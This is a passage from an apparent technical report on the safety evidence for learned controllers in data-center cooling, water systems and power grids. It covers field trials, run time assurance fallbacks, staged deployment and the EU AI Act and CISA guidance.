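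Another Google team found the same problem on a server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues trained one model on three hours of random changes they made to fans and water valves, within ranges known to be safe, and another on a week of ordinary operation. Each model then guided the cooling for about a day. When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, cooling cost about 7 per cent less with the model trained on random changes. Over all conditions, the costs were nearly the same, but temperature and pressure strayed further from their targets with the model trained on ordinary operation.

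*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy a model actually saves. A digital twin can also predict accurately without being a reliable guide to energy savings, and Cornish and colleagues showed that operating records may not reveal this fault. Sensitivity tests would be an easy way to catch the worst cases, though they can check only effects that engineers already know.

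### Constraints on actions and results

The Trane controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. An action constraint might cap a chiller's temperature setting. Software can check the setting before sending the command, so compliance with action constraints could be guaranteed. An observation constraint might require the chilled water to stay below a certain temperature for the next 15 minutes. Nobody could guarantee that, because checking it in advance requires a prediction.

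The controller therefore left a margin for uncertainty. Ten neural networks predicted the result of each action, and the controller rejected the action unless

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions and u is the limit. With a limit of 7.2°C, an action with an average prediction of 7.0°C passes if σ is 0.1°C, but fails if σ is 0.3°C. As with any ensemble, the margin gives no protection against an error that all ten networks share.

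The controller compared up to 100,000 candidate actions and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions, it instead tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. These were small experiments on a working plant, and the action constraints and the old controls kept them within bounds.

Writing down the constraints was difficult because building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation but had never needed to express every limit mathematically. Some combinations of constraints left the learned controller with no permitted action, and others prevented it from doing things that the old controller did routinely. Both controllers sometimes broke the observation constraints, partly because people had set them too tightly. Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller broke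 them about as often as the old one. That is reassuring about comfort in a building, but matching the old controller would be a weak standard for a hard safety limit.

The researchers also used a hand-written rule, rather than the learned model, to decide how many chillers to run. They did this because chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once every two hours, and the model looked only 15 minutes ahead. The trials show that a learned controller can work well alongside such a rule, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle slower decisions itself.

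At one site, a chiller's own temperature sensor read about 1.1°C higher than the sensor used to check the limit. The controller learned to set the chiller 1.1°C above the limit, so the water arrived exactly at the limit. This adaptation carries a risk because, if a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 1.1°C too warm until the controller adapted or another check corrected it. Luo and colleagues found that recalibrations caused sudden jumps in the plant's data.

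### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Meta, by contrast, trained its controller in a physics simulator. The simulator represents each building's shape, materials, equipment and control rules, so training can include conditions missing from the records. Meta says it was unwilling to let a controller learn by trial and error on a live site because of risks such as overheating.

The resulting policy has controlled the air supply in a pilot at one data center region since 2021. It used 20 per cent less fan energy and 4 per cent less water on average, and temperatures stayed within specification. The policy sets only the airflow, whereas the controller in the Trane trials chose 12 settings. The change in airflow may also have been modest. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a 7 per cent reduction in speed would save about 20 per cent of the energy.

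Meta had checked an earlier version of the simulator against the Texas winter storm of February 2021. Engineers entered the starting conditions, then ran it for 15 days with only the outdoor conditions, server load, and temperature and airflow settings as inputs. The simulated supply air temperature differed from the measured one by an average of 0.3°C, according to Meta. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 0.7°C.

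The replay tested the simulator in extreme weather, and the engineers did not fit the model to the sensor data first. But a control loop holds the supply air close to its target in both the building and the simulator, which makes it easier for the two to agree on that temperature. The simulator also reproduced how the system mixed hot and cold air, which is harder, although Meta gives no error figure for this. The replay used the airflow settings recorded during the storm, so it did not test how the building would respond to a new policy's choices.

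Meta's pilot is therefore good evidence that simulator training can work for cooling. But it doesn't show how much of the success came from the simulator's accuracy and how much from the task's tolerance for error, since the policy adjusts one setting and the temperature can safely range from 18 to 30°C. Meta was extending the method to its other data centers when it published the results in 2024.

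### Learning from records in a production data center

Zhan and colleagues trained their controller on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data center in China that hosted a large video-sharing website. Their 2,000 hours of trials in 2024 are relevant here mainly because they show how the operator granted control.

At first the operator allowed the policy to run only four of the air-cooling units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. If the policy had made a serious mistake then, the other units could have compensated for at least part of it. After good results, the operator let the policy run six units, then all 10 or 11. The energy savings grew as the policy controlled more units.

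Zhan and colleagues' comparisons provide weaker evidence than alternating the controllers daily would have. Most compared periods of about six or seven hours with similar server loads. In a longer test, the learned policy ran for 14 days and the conventional controllers for the next 14. The learned policy used less energy at every level of server load, but a change in conditions between the two periods could have affected the size of the difference.

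The team compared rival methods in a small test room with 22 servers because it could not risk a failure at the production site. Two of the other learning methods let the air exceed its temperature limit too often. One learned controller's safe record is therefore poor evidence that another, trained differently, will be safe, even when both do the same job.

### Comparing the savings

Companies often present such figures side by side, even though the figures measure different things. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. The institute, which advises the data center industry, notes that Google's 2016 result is still the best-known benchmark.

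| Controller | Reported saving | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 40% | Cooling energy | Recommendations switched off |
| Google, 2018 | 12%, rising to about 30% | Energy per unit of cooling | Past performance |
| Google and Trane | 9% and 13% | Chiller plant energy | Hand-written controls on alternate days |
| Meta | 20% | Supply fan energy | Previous control method |
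| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | Air-cooling energy relative to server energy | Conventional controls at similar loads |
| *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* | Up to 4.09% | Energy in cooling case studies | Conventional control |

The 4 per cent saving in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* does not necessarily mean that its controller is worse than one that saves 20 per cent. The existing controls may have been better, or the saving may be a percentage of the electricity used by more equipment. For example, in one of Zhan and colleagues' server rooms, the air-cooling units used about 25 kilowatts and the servers about 555, so an 18 per cent saving on the cooling units was less than 1 per cent of the room's electricity.

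Google's newer disclosures do not show how well its controller performs today. Google reports that overhead across its data centers in 2025 was 9 per cent of the energy used for computing, but this figure combines the effects of building design, climate, equipment and software. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) discusses the company's efficiency and cooling but gives no separate result for the learned controller.

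### What the trials leave unknown

These deployments show that learned controllers can save energy in ordinary operation while mostly staying within their constraints. Several teams reached that result with different training methods, so it probably does not depend on one company's equipment or one favourable test.

None of them measured how often such a controller fails dangerously. Gamble and Gao describe Google's system as safe and dependable, but don't give its total operating hours or the number of times it handed control back. By the rule of three, Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a dangerous failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 670 hours, at 95% confidence. This bound also assumes that the controller stayed the same throughout, but their trials covered several stages of control.

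The Trane record has a similar limitation. Half of each three-month trial is about 1,100 hours per site, and the team retrained the model every day. The trials therefore tested a training procedure under human supervision more than any one version of the policy. They also covered only one season at each site. The survey of reinforcement learning for economics describes them as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

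Knowing how often the old controls had to take over would help outsiders judge the learned controllers. Suppose a controller runs for a year without overheating any servers, but the old controls take over 50 times, or about once a week. That is a good record for the cooling system as a whole, but not for the learned controller. Luo and colleagues mention that some data faults were discovered only when the building's control system disconnected the controller, but they do not report how often this happened.

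Alternating days would not solve this problem for the regional grid. It could give a fair comparison of two voltage controllers within a few months, because voltage needs correcting every day. But the region has two emergencies a year, and the learned controller would be in charge for only about one of them.

### What a power grid lacks

These trials were acceptable because errors in cooling usually develop slowly, one company often owns everything at risk, and the old controls can take over at almost any time.

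Suppose a server room produces 600 kilowatts of heat, and it takes 30 megajoules to warm its air and equipment by 1°C. If a controller provides 5 per cent too little cooling, the room warms by 0.3°C in the five minutes before the next decision, so monitoring software has time to detect and correct the mistake. If all cooling is lost, the room warms by 1°C every 50 seconds. Data centers therefore have fast emergencies, and the published trials give little evidence that learned controllers can manage them. Some power grid controls must act even faster. Qatar's load-shedding scheme has 400 milliseconds to act, which is 1/750 of the interval between the cooling controller's decisions.

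Google could also weigh the energy saving against the risk to its own servers and stop the experiment at any time. The Trane trials needed more negotiation because researchers, the equipment supplier and building managers had to agree on the constraints. A grid operator's mistake can cut off hospitals, damage other companies' equipment and spread to neighbouring regions. The people affected may have no say in the trial and gain little from the savings.

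At the Trane sites, the hand-written controller ran the plant by default, and staff had to turn a switch before the learned controller could act. The hand-written controller took over again if the learned one broke a constraint by too much or found no permitted action, or if either company became uneasy about it. Trane then had to turn the switch again before the learned controller could resume. This worked because the hand-written controller could still cool a building that had become slightly warm. The old controls on a grid may be unable to rescue it once it has just lost several lines, so they would have to take over before the damage was done.

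## Safety limits and fallback control

Learned controllers at Google and the Trane sites could run real equipment before anyone knew how often they failed, because simpler controls limited their actions and could take over from them. This suggests that if a simple, trusted layer keeps the system safe whatever the learned controller does, the operator needs to certify only that layer. Testing the learned controller in simulation would then matter only for its efficiency, not its safety.

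### Proposing, checking and taking over

Engineers call such a layer run time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a near-term path to certifying autonomous controllers. It works in four steps:

1. The learned controller reads the state of the system and proposes an action.
2. A checker predicts the result and compares it with fixed limits.
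3. If the result is acceptable, the action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the checker either substitutes the closest acceptable action or hands over to the fallback control.
4. The fallback stays in charge until the system meets a release condition, such as a tank being half full again.

American F-16 jets have carried a layer of this kind since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover, and at about the third call the automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

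The system's response did not depend on why the pilot was diving. A checker likewise does not depend on how a neural network reaches its decisions, so the operator would not have to verify the checker again each time developers retrained the network. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues intend the layer to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also treats such a layer as a complement to testing and verification.

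### The recovery condition

The checker has to keep the system in what *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls recoverable states. If the fallback takes over in one of these states, the system stays within its limits from then on. A system can be within its limits but not in a recoverable state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

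A water tank shows what this requires. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) describes a real water system with 16,000 cubic metres of storage and a maximum level of 10 metres. Operators keep at least 3 metres of water in reserve for unexpected situations. If the tank's sides are vertical, each metre of depth holds 1,600 cubic metres. The other figures in this example are invented.

Suppose the town uses 1,600 cubic metres an hour in the evening, and the learned controller has switched off the pumps to wait for cheaper electricity. The level falls by 1 metre an hour. The checker reads the level every 15 minutes, and the pumps take another 15 minutes to reach full flow, so the reaction delay can be half an hour. The pumps then deliver only 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level keeps falling by 0.25 metres an hour until demand drops, up to three hours later. The fallback therefore has to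 take over at a level of at least:

minimum level + (fall rate × delay) + (slower fall rate × remaining peak) = 3 + (1 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 3) = 4.25 metres

A level of 4 metres is within the limits but not recoverable, because the tank would fall to 2.75 metres even if the fallback worked perfectly.

This calculation needs only a few numbers and no model of the neural network or the town's pipes, but the numbers have to be right. If the evening peak lasts five hours instead of three, a fallback that takes over at 4.25 metres lets the level drop to 2.5 metres.

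### Filters for water and power

Ledesma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, tested an action filter on a small laboratory network with real pumps and a raised tank. The filter predicted the tank level one step ahead and replaced any action that would take the level too high or too low. Without a filter, learned controllers had repeatedly crossed the safety limits during training.

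The filter's first model of the network was little more than a guess at the tank's dimensions and the average demand. The software corrected this model with measurements as it ran and added a margin for the remaining uncertainty. In a test of about 15 hours, the filter intervened often during the first three hours, then mostly when the tank level was near its limits. The level stayed within those limits from about the sixth hour.

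However, Ledesma assumed that the pumps could always correct a dangerous trend within one step, in effect assuming that the recovery condition holds. The software also ignored the uncertainty margin whenever it exceeded half the permitted range. A margin that wide would have left no acceptable level, but ignoring it removed the protection when the predictions were least certain.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, designed filters that adjust the power from inverters to keep a power grid's frequency within 0.07 hertz of normal. They tested the filters only in simulation, on a standard grid with 39 connection points, and used them to supplement conventional controls, not learned ones. When demand suddenly rose by 300, 150 and 75 megawatts at three places, the filters kept the frequency within the limit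 at several inverters where it had fallen below without them. When the researchers capped the inverters' power, two inverters reached the cap and the frequency at one fell below the limit.

Some methods train a controller to respect limits instead of blocking its actions. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports a voltage violation rate of 1.441 per cent on a 36-point test network, the lowest among the methods it compared. This training may be good, but an operator could not rely on it as a limit because it still allows some violations. Other researchers train the filter that checks the controller's actions. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such a filter in simulation, including on a model of four connected water tanks. A trained filter helps with certification only if engineers can verify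 it after training.

### Limits that depend on a doubtful model

As at the Trane sites, a checker can guarantee that commands, such as a generator's output, stay within limits, but it has to rely on a model to keep the results, such as grid voltage, within theirs. Su and colleagues warn that a controller can satisfy its constraints in theory and still break them in service because the model differs from the real system.

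Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed their filters with a simplified model of the grid and tested them in a more detailed one. Neither model showed violations as long as the filter's time constant, which sets how quickly it responds, was at most about 12 milliseconds. As they slowed the filter further, violations appeared first in the detailed model. An engineer who relied on the simplified model could therefore have chosen a setting that was too slow.

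Physical tests can reveal the same problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a vehicle whose fallback had to keep it within 1 metre of its path. The fallback stepped in about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Simulations had confirmed that the design was safe, but the researchers had to add safety margins on the real vehicle to allow for behaviour missing from their model. A simulation study cannot find such problems if its controller is given the true dynamics of the simulated plant, as in *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025).

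Such errors matter more if a learned controller saves money by running equipment closer to its limits than operators did. A checker that underestimates a power line's loading by 3 percentage points would let the line run at up to 103 per cent of its rating.

### Emergencies with no safe state to return to

The recovery condition is easiest to meet when the system can stop. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that one of its filters is valid for a simulated car because a stationary car is safe in its tests. An aircraft can't stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that it can fly in a safe circle.

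When a grid has just lost a large power station, doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. If the grid's frequency is falling by 0.625 hertz per second, it drops by a quarter of a hertz in 400 milliseconds. Yet the checker in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* did nothing whenever it blocked an action, which happened an average of 23.6 times per run in the tests with forced outages.

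The regional operator could use its hand-written load-shedding scheme as the fallback. Suppose that scheme can save the grid in 90 of every 100 emergencies. A well-designed safety layer could ensure that the learned controller did no worse in those 90, provided the layer switched to the fallback in time. In the other ten, which are the main reason to want a learned controller, the fallback could not save the grid even if it took over at the start, so the layer guarantees nothing.

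### When the fallback fails

The fallback can also fail at the same time as the learned controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that this protection works only if the fallback and the switching software run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the learned controller, a crash stops all three. The learned controller and the fallback may also rely on the same faulty sensor. If the water tank's level sensor sticks at 5 metres, the checker will let the pumps stay off, and the real level will reach 3 metres two hours later. A separate float switch that starts the pumps directly would prevent this.

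In some systems, the fallback is a human operator. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, advises operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A person could take over the water tank, where the delay is half an hour, but not a load-shedding scheme that has to act within 400 milliseconds.

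CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Suppose the regional grid has two emergencies a year, shared among five shift teams, so each team handles one every two and a half years. If the learned controller takes over nine in ten emergencies, each team will handle one every 25 years. Drills can replace some of that practice, but the operator would have to run them on a training simulator, which may share the test simulator's errors.

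### Several controllers, each within its limits

A checker that tests one controller's actions usually assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose a power line is at 90 per cent of its rating and two controllers each propose an action that would add 6 percentage points. Each checker predicts 96 per cent and approves the action, but the two actions together bring the line to 102 per cent.

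Controllers can also overcorrect together. Suppose the voltage is 2 per cent low and ten controllers can each raise or lower it by up to 0.5 percentage points at a time. If all ten raise it by the full amount at once, it ends up 3 per cent high. If all ten then lower it by the full amount, it returns to 2 per cent low, and the cycle can repeat. Copies of the same learned policy are especially likely to do this because they react to the same readings in the same way. CISA lists cascading failure from more tightly coupled actions among the risks of AI in industrial control.

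Engineers can reduce the danger by designing the controllers together. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's ideal filter needs information from the whole grid, but they derived local versions that use only each inverter's own frequency measurements. These kept the frequency within its limits in simulations with five and with seven inverter sites. However, all the filters came from one model and one design, and a real grid may have controllers from many companies. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) surveys methods for several learning controllers and lists scaling these methods to large power systems as a remaining challenge.

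### Margins, measurements and caps

Wider margins are the simplest answer to uncertain limits. If the water utility raised the takeover level from 4.25 to 5.25 metres, the tank could withstand an evening peak four hours longer than expected, but the controller would have about 17 per cent less storage to use, which would reduce its savings. On a grid, a wider margin also makes the fallback take over earlier and more often.

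Utilities can also measure some limits in the field, for example by timing how long a pump takes to start or fitting a temperature sensor to a power line. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), a paper on drug production, describes software that learns its safety margin from recorded violations and relearns it when their average cost changes. This method suits processes in which a small violation does little harm, but not power grids, where violations can cause blackouts.

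Where an absolute limit is hard to set, an operator can limit the new controller's risk relative to the old one's. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) limits a learned controller's safety risk to (1 + λ) times that of an existing trusted controller, so if λ is 0.1, the risk can be at most 10 per cent higher. The protection this limit gives depends on how safe the trusted controller is and how well risk is measured. In that paper, the measure of risk depends on how the water level compares with its normal value.

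The operator can also cap how much capacity one controller can move. If the region keeps 100 megawatts in reserve, a controller that can move only 20 cannot exhaust the reserve, however bad its decisions are. The operator also needs a cap on the total, because six such controllers acting together could move 120 megawatts. But a low cap makes the controller less useful in an emergency. Qatar's scheme, for example, had to shed about 432 megawatts in its test. A cap in megawatts also does not account for how the power is used, such as to run a compressor that a gas-fired power station depends on.

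### What the operator still has to prove

With limits and a fallback, the water tank's safety depends much less on the simulator. If the learned controller had exploited a simulator error during training, it might waste electricity, but the fallback would still start the pumps at 4.25 metres. The utility instead needs evidence about the pumps, the sensor, the reaction delay and the length of the evening peak, and it can collect much of this on ordinary days. However, even if no peak lasted longer than three hours in a year, the true average could still be as high as about three such peaks a year, at 95 per cent confidence, so the utility would need some extra margin.

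For the regional grid, the layer could stop the learned controller from disconnecting customers on a quiet day or from ever shedding a critical feeder. The operator could justify those limits largely with measurements and an accurate list of critical sites. But the operator would need a model of the grid under severe stress to decide which emergencies the fallback can still handle. The claim that the learned controller would do better in the emergencies the fallback can't handle still depends on the simulator and all six premises.

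## What field trials would have to show

Limits and a fallback can stop a learned controller from making an ordinary day worse. But the case that it would beat the old scheme in an emergency still depends on the simulator, because the regional operator has too few emergencies to compare the two from real outcomes. Field trials can instead test the assumptions behind the simulated result at a scale where an error does little harm. In a staged deployment, the controller gains more authority only after meeting a target that the operator set before the current stage began.

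### Trials outside data centers

Published trials on real infrastructure are few, and most cover a single plant. In one of the longest, in early 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, let a controller trained by reinforcement learning operate a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in a row. The controller later went into regular use there. By the rule of three, 35 days without a dangerous failure exclude only failure rates above one per 280 hours. The coal plant experiments in Su and colleagues' review lasted at most an hour and a half.

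Ledesma's 15-hour run used a laboratory water network, and the twin tested on records from two Danish wastewater plants was not used to control anything. Forward's proposal for data networks covers testing a change on a twin before it goes live.

Research on power grids has done less testing outside simulation. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a voltage controller called Grid Mind in offline simulations, then tested it in tens of thousands of scenarios on a standard grid with 14 connection points. PNNL, an American national laboratory, describes a project that trains a controller on a simulated grid with only two connection points, and lists its code and publications as "in progress". At ERCOT, control room staff use machine learning for advice.

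More trials may follow. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Some trials may also have gone unreported, because utilities have little reason to publish them.

### The stages

A staged trial for the regional grid could have five steps.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that should stop progress |
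|---|---|---|---|
| Registered predictions | Simulator errors under the existing control | How the grid responds to new kinds of action | Too many outcomes outside the predicted range |
| Shadow mode | Late, missing or forbidden commands | The effect of commands that nobody carried out | Any command that breaks a fixed safety rule |
| Advice to operators | The effects of advice that staff accept | The effects of advice they reject, and of very fast actions | Staff accept deliberately bad advice in drills |
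| Control of a small share of capacity | Feedback between the controller and real equipment | The effects of large actions | Swings that die away more slowly as the share grows |
| Wider authority | Performance in the emergencies that occur | Performance in those that do not | An emergency that ends worse than predicted |

Someone other than the developer should judge each result. A controller that fails should go back at least one stage, because fixing it mid-trial changes the controller being tested.

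### Predictions registered before events

A registered prediction is a forecast that the developer files with an outside party before anyone knows the outcome. Nobody knows when the next disturbance will come, so the developer files a frozen copy of the simulator and written instructions for running it. After a disturbance, the outside party enters the initial fault and the grid's condition just before it, runs the simulator, and compares the result with recordings of what happened.

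When replaying a past grid disturbance, the tester should enter only the initial fault into the simulator. Engineers often enter the later power station trips too, but then the test no longer checks whether the simulator could predict them.

Each prediction needs a range as well as a best estimate. Suppose the simulator gives a range for the lowest frequency that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Over 20 disturbances, we would expect about two misses. A simulator with correct ranges would have only about a 4 per cent chance of missing five or more, so five misses is a reasonable point to stop the trial. However, a simulator whose ranges contain the true value only seven times in ten would still have about a one in four chance of passing.

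A developer could avoid misses by predicting very wide ranges. Statisticians discourage this with the interval score, where lower is better:

score = width of range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed it

Here α is the share of outcomes expected to fall outside the range, so 2/α is 20 for a 90 per cent range. A range from 49.5 to 49.7 hertz scores 0.2 if it contains the outcome. If the frequency falls to 49.45 hertz, the score is 0.2 + 20 × 0.05, or 1.2. A range from 49.2 to 49.8 hertz scores 0.6 in both cases, which is worse than the narrower range when that range contains the outcome and better when it misses.

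The recordings for such a test are easy to collect. NASPI's *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), from a North American group that promotes phasor measurement units, reports that recordings of natural disturbances let engineers check a power plant's model up to ten times a year. Standards at the time required only one check every ten years. At ten disturbances a year, recording 20 would take two years.

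The predictions should include how quickly power swings die away, as well as the lowest frequency the grid reaches. According to NASPI, Alberta separated from the rest of the western grid in August 2000 after power swings that planners, relying on simulations, had expected to fade. A developer who had registered only a frequency prediction for that event could have missed the simulation's most important error.

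Good scores at this stage are evidence that the simulator is accurate only for the actions that operators and existing equipment took. The developer should therefore keep registering predictions in every later stage, including the expected effect of each action the new controller takes. Checking those expected effects against the results is the first direct test of whether the simulator is right about the controller's actions.

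### Why shadow mode leaves the loop open

In shadow mode, each new reading reflects what staff or the existing equipment did, not what the controller proposed. A shadow-mode trial of any length therefore can't show how the controller would handle the results of its own commands.

This can hide a serious flaw. Suppose voltage responds to a transformer change twice as strongly on the real grid as in the simulator. In the simulator, the controller learns commands that correct 110 per cent of any error, which leaves a small error in the other direction that soon disappears. On the real grid, the same commands would correct 220 per cent of the error. A voltage that was 1 per cent low would become 1.2 per cent high, then 1.44 per cent low, and after ten steps it would be about 6 per cent from normal.

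None of this would appear in shadow mode. Staff would keep the voltage steady as usual, and engineers who checked the logged commands in the same simulator would see the errors shrink almost to zero. Registered predictions might still reveal the problem, because the staff's own transformer changes would have about twice the predicted effect.

Shadow mode is still worth running for a year, to cover every season. It also gives staff practice at keeping records good enough to reconstruct the controller's decisions, which Wilden's expert thought most utilities could not do. Without such records, an operator would learn little from any later stage. CISA and its partners recommend logging a system's inputs and outputs under its own identity, separate from those of human users and other machines.

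### Advice that staff can refuse

Once staff can act on the controller's advice, some of its choices reach the grid, but the record is selective because staff mostly accept advice they already agree with. Suppose they accept 700 of 1,000 recommendations, and 690 of those work. The success rate for accepted recommendations is nearly 99 per cent. Nobody knows what the other 300 would have done, so the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 69 to 99 per cent.

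The operator can narrow that range by having software choose at random between options that engineers judge equally safe, such as two ways of sharing power between lightly loaded lines. The choice then does not depend on anything that staff know but the records omit, so the operator can compare the outcomes fairly. The random fan and valve changes on Google's server floor served a similar purpose. The operator cannot use this method for options that staff consider dangerous, which may include the controller's most novel actions.

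Advice also changes how people work. If the controller is usually right, tired staff may stop checking its advice. The operator can test for this by including some bad recommendations in training simulator drills, where accepting them does no harm.

A load-shedding scheme that must act within 400 milliseconds cannot go through this stage, because nobody could read its advice in time. Its developers would have to move it straight from shadow mode to direct control of a small share, with correspondingly tighter limits.

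### Control of a small share

The next step is to let the controller act directly on, say, 20 megawatts of adjustable load or the voltage equipment at one substation. For the first time, its commands pass through real communication links to real equipment, and it has to respond to their effects. The flaw in the transformer example would appear within minutes, and the fallback could take over with little harm done.

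Success at a small scale does not guarantee success at a larger one. Suppose each substation's controller corrects 30 per cent of a shared voltage error at every step. With k substations acting at once, the error that remains is

(1 − 0.3k) × the previous error

One substation leaves 70 per cent of the voltage error after each correction, and three leave 10 per cent. Six overshoot, leaving an error 80 per cent as large in the opposite direction, so the voltage swings back and forth by a shrinking amount. With seven, each swing is 10 per cent larger than the one before.

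An operator who added one substation at a time, rather than going straight from four to eight, would see the swings lasting longer at five and six and could stop there. The share should therefore grow in small steps, and after each step the operator should measure how quickly disturbances die away. Comparing only the average voltage could miss the trend.

The operator should also record how often and why the fallback takes over. Frequent takeovers in a small trial are a reason to stop, even if customers noticed nothing.

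### Wider authority

The controller could then take charge of whole classes of emergency, starting with those in which the old scheme could still recover the system if the controller failed. With two emergencies a year, this stage will not produce strong statistical evidence within a reasonable time.

The operator can still learn a lot from each emergency by comparing hundreds of recorded voltages and flows with the registered predictions and checking how close each line came to its limit. If the controller succeeds but comes within 1 per cent of collapse, when the simulator had predicted a margin of 15 per cent, the result should count against its approval.

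People will also want to know whether the old control scheme would have handled the emergency better. The emergency happened only once, so this comparison has to be simulated, and the result is only as trustworthy as the simulator's record of registered predictions for similar events.

### Learning about extremes safely

Operators can learn something about severe conditions by deliberately disturbing the grid slightly. For example, they could briefly change the power on an HVDC link and measure how the rest of the grid responds. But small responses get lost in the grid's everyday variation.

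Suppose a 5-megawatt pulse changes the flow on a distant line by 3 megawatts, while that flow normally varies by about 15 megawatts. Averaging n independent pulses reduces the random error to 15/√n megawatts. The operator would need 900 pulses to bring the error down to 0.5 megawatts, a sixth of the effect. A 20-megawatt pulse has four times the effect, so about 56 would give the same relative accuracy.

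Such tests measure how quickly swings die away under the day's conditions. They could warn an operator that the grid was approaching the state of the western grid in August 1996, when swings were barely dying away before they began to grow. They reveal little about sudden changes. A relay set to open at 600 megawatts does not open during a pulse that takes the line from 400 to 412, and air conditioners do not stall when the voltage dips by half a per cent.

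Planned islanding allows larger disturbances. The operator picks a district with its own generators, adjusts them until almost no power flows in or out, and disconnects the district from the grid. Hospitals and other critical sites have backup supplies ready, and staff can reconnect the district if the frequency drifts too far. If the island has the same inertia constant as the region, losing 2 of its 20 megawatts of generation initially makes the frequency fall as fast as losing a tenth of the region's generation would.

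The island has real customers, but their mix of equipment may differ from the region's. A trial on a mild spring morning with every crew on standby also poorly reproduces the conditions of an ice storm. The operator would also need consent from the customers, or at least from a regulator.

Natural disturbances are the remaining source of evidence, and recorders should capture every one at high speed. Bob Zavadil of Enernex warned the NASPI workshop that grids have few useful events, so the right data may take a long time to collect. Dmitry Kosterev's team at Bonneville cautioned that recordings can improve a model of customer load, but nobody can fully predict how load will behave. The team also wanted recordings of the electrical waveform itself, because customers connect to individual phases of the supply and the usual averaged measurements hide differences between the phases.

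### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The definition excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A controller sold to save energy could therefore still be high-risk if it could cause a blackout.

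The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't fully settle which AI systems are high-risk. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. Similar software is not high-risk if a human operator checks the anomalies and the software only adds to the available information. Software that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk either, even though the Commission accepts that forecast errors could affect stability. None of the electricity or water examples is a controller that acts by itself. The nearest comparison is AI that adjusts traffic lights, which is high-risk. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

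So a learned controller might fall outside the high-risk rules while it only gives advice, and come under them once it can open breakers. If so, those rules would not have required its developer to collect evidence during the earlier stages, when doing so is cheapest.

The duties for critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027. A controller in service by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the provision doesn't specify whether retraining counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

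The European Commission's *Article 9* sets the central testing requirement, which is that providers must test a high-risk system before it enters service, against measures and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. This is a sound rule that would prevent a developer from choosing a pass mark after seeing the score. But the article lets the provider choose the thresholds, does not require anyone to validate the simulator used in the tests, and makes testing in real-world conditions optional.

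A provider can run field trials with a utility before approval, but it needs a testing plan and the consent of the national market surveillance authority, according to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. Unless national law requires express permission, the authority is taken to have consented if it doesn't respond within 30 days, which is very little time to review a trial on a live grid.

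### Guidance from CISA and the role of NERC

On 3 December 2025, CISA published guidance backed by nine agencies in seven countries, including America's NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance comes closer to a staged trial than Article 9 does. CISA and its partners tell operators to begin on equipment built for testing, where crude models let them repeat tests quickly, and then move to realistic systems that include hardware in the loop. The AI should go into production for further tests only after "sufficient testing".

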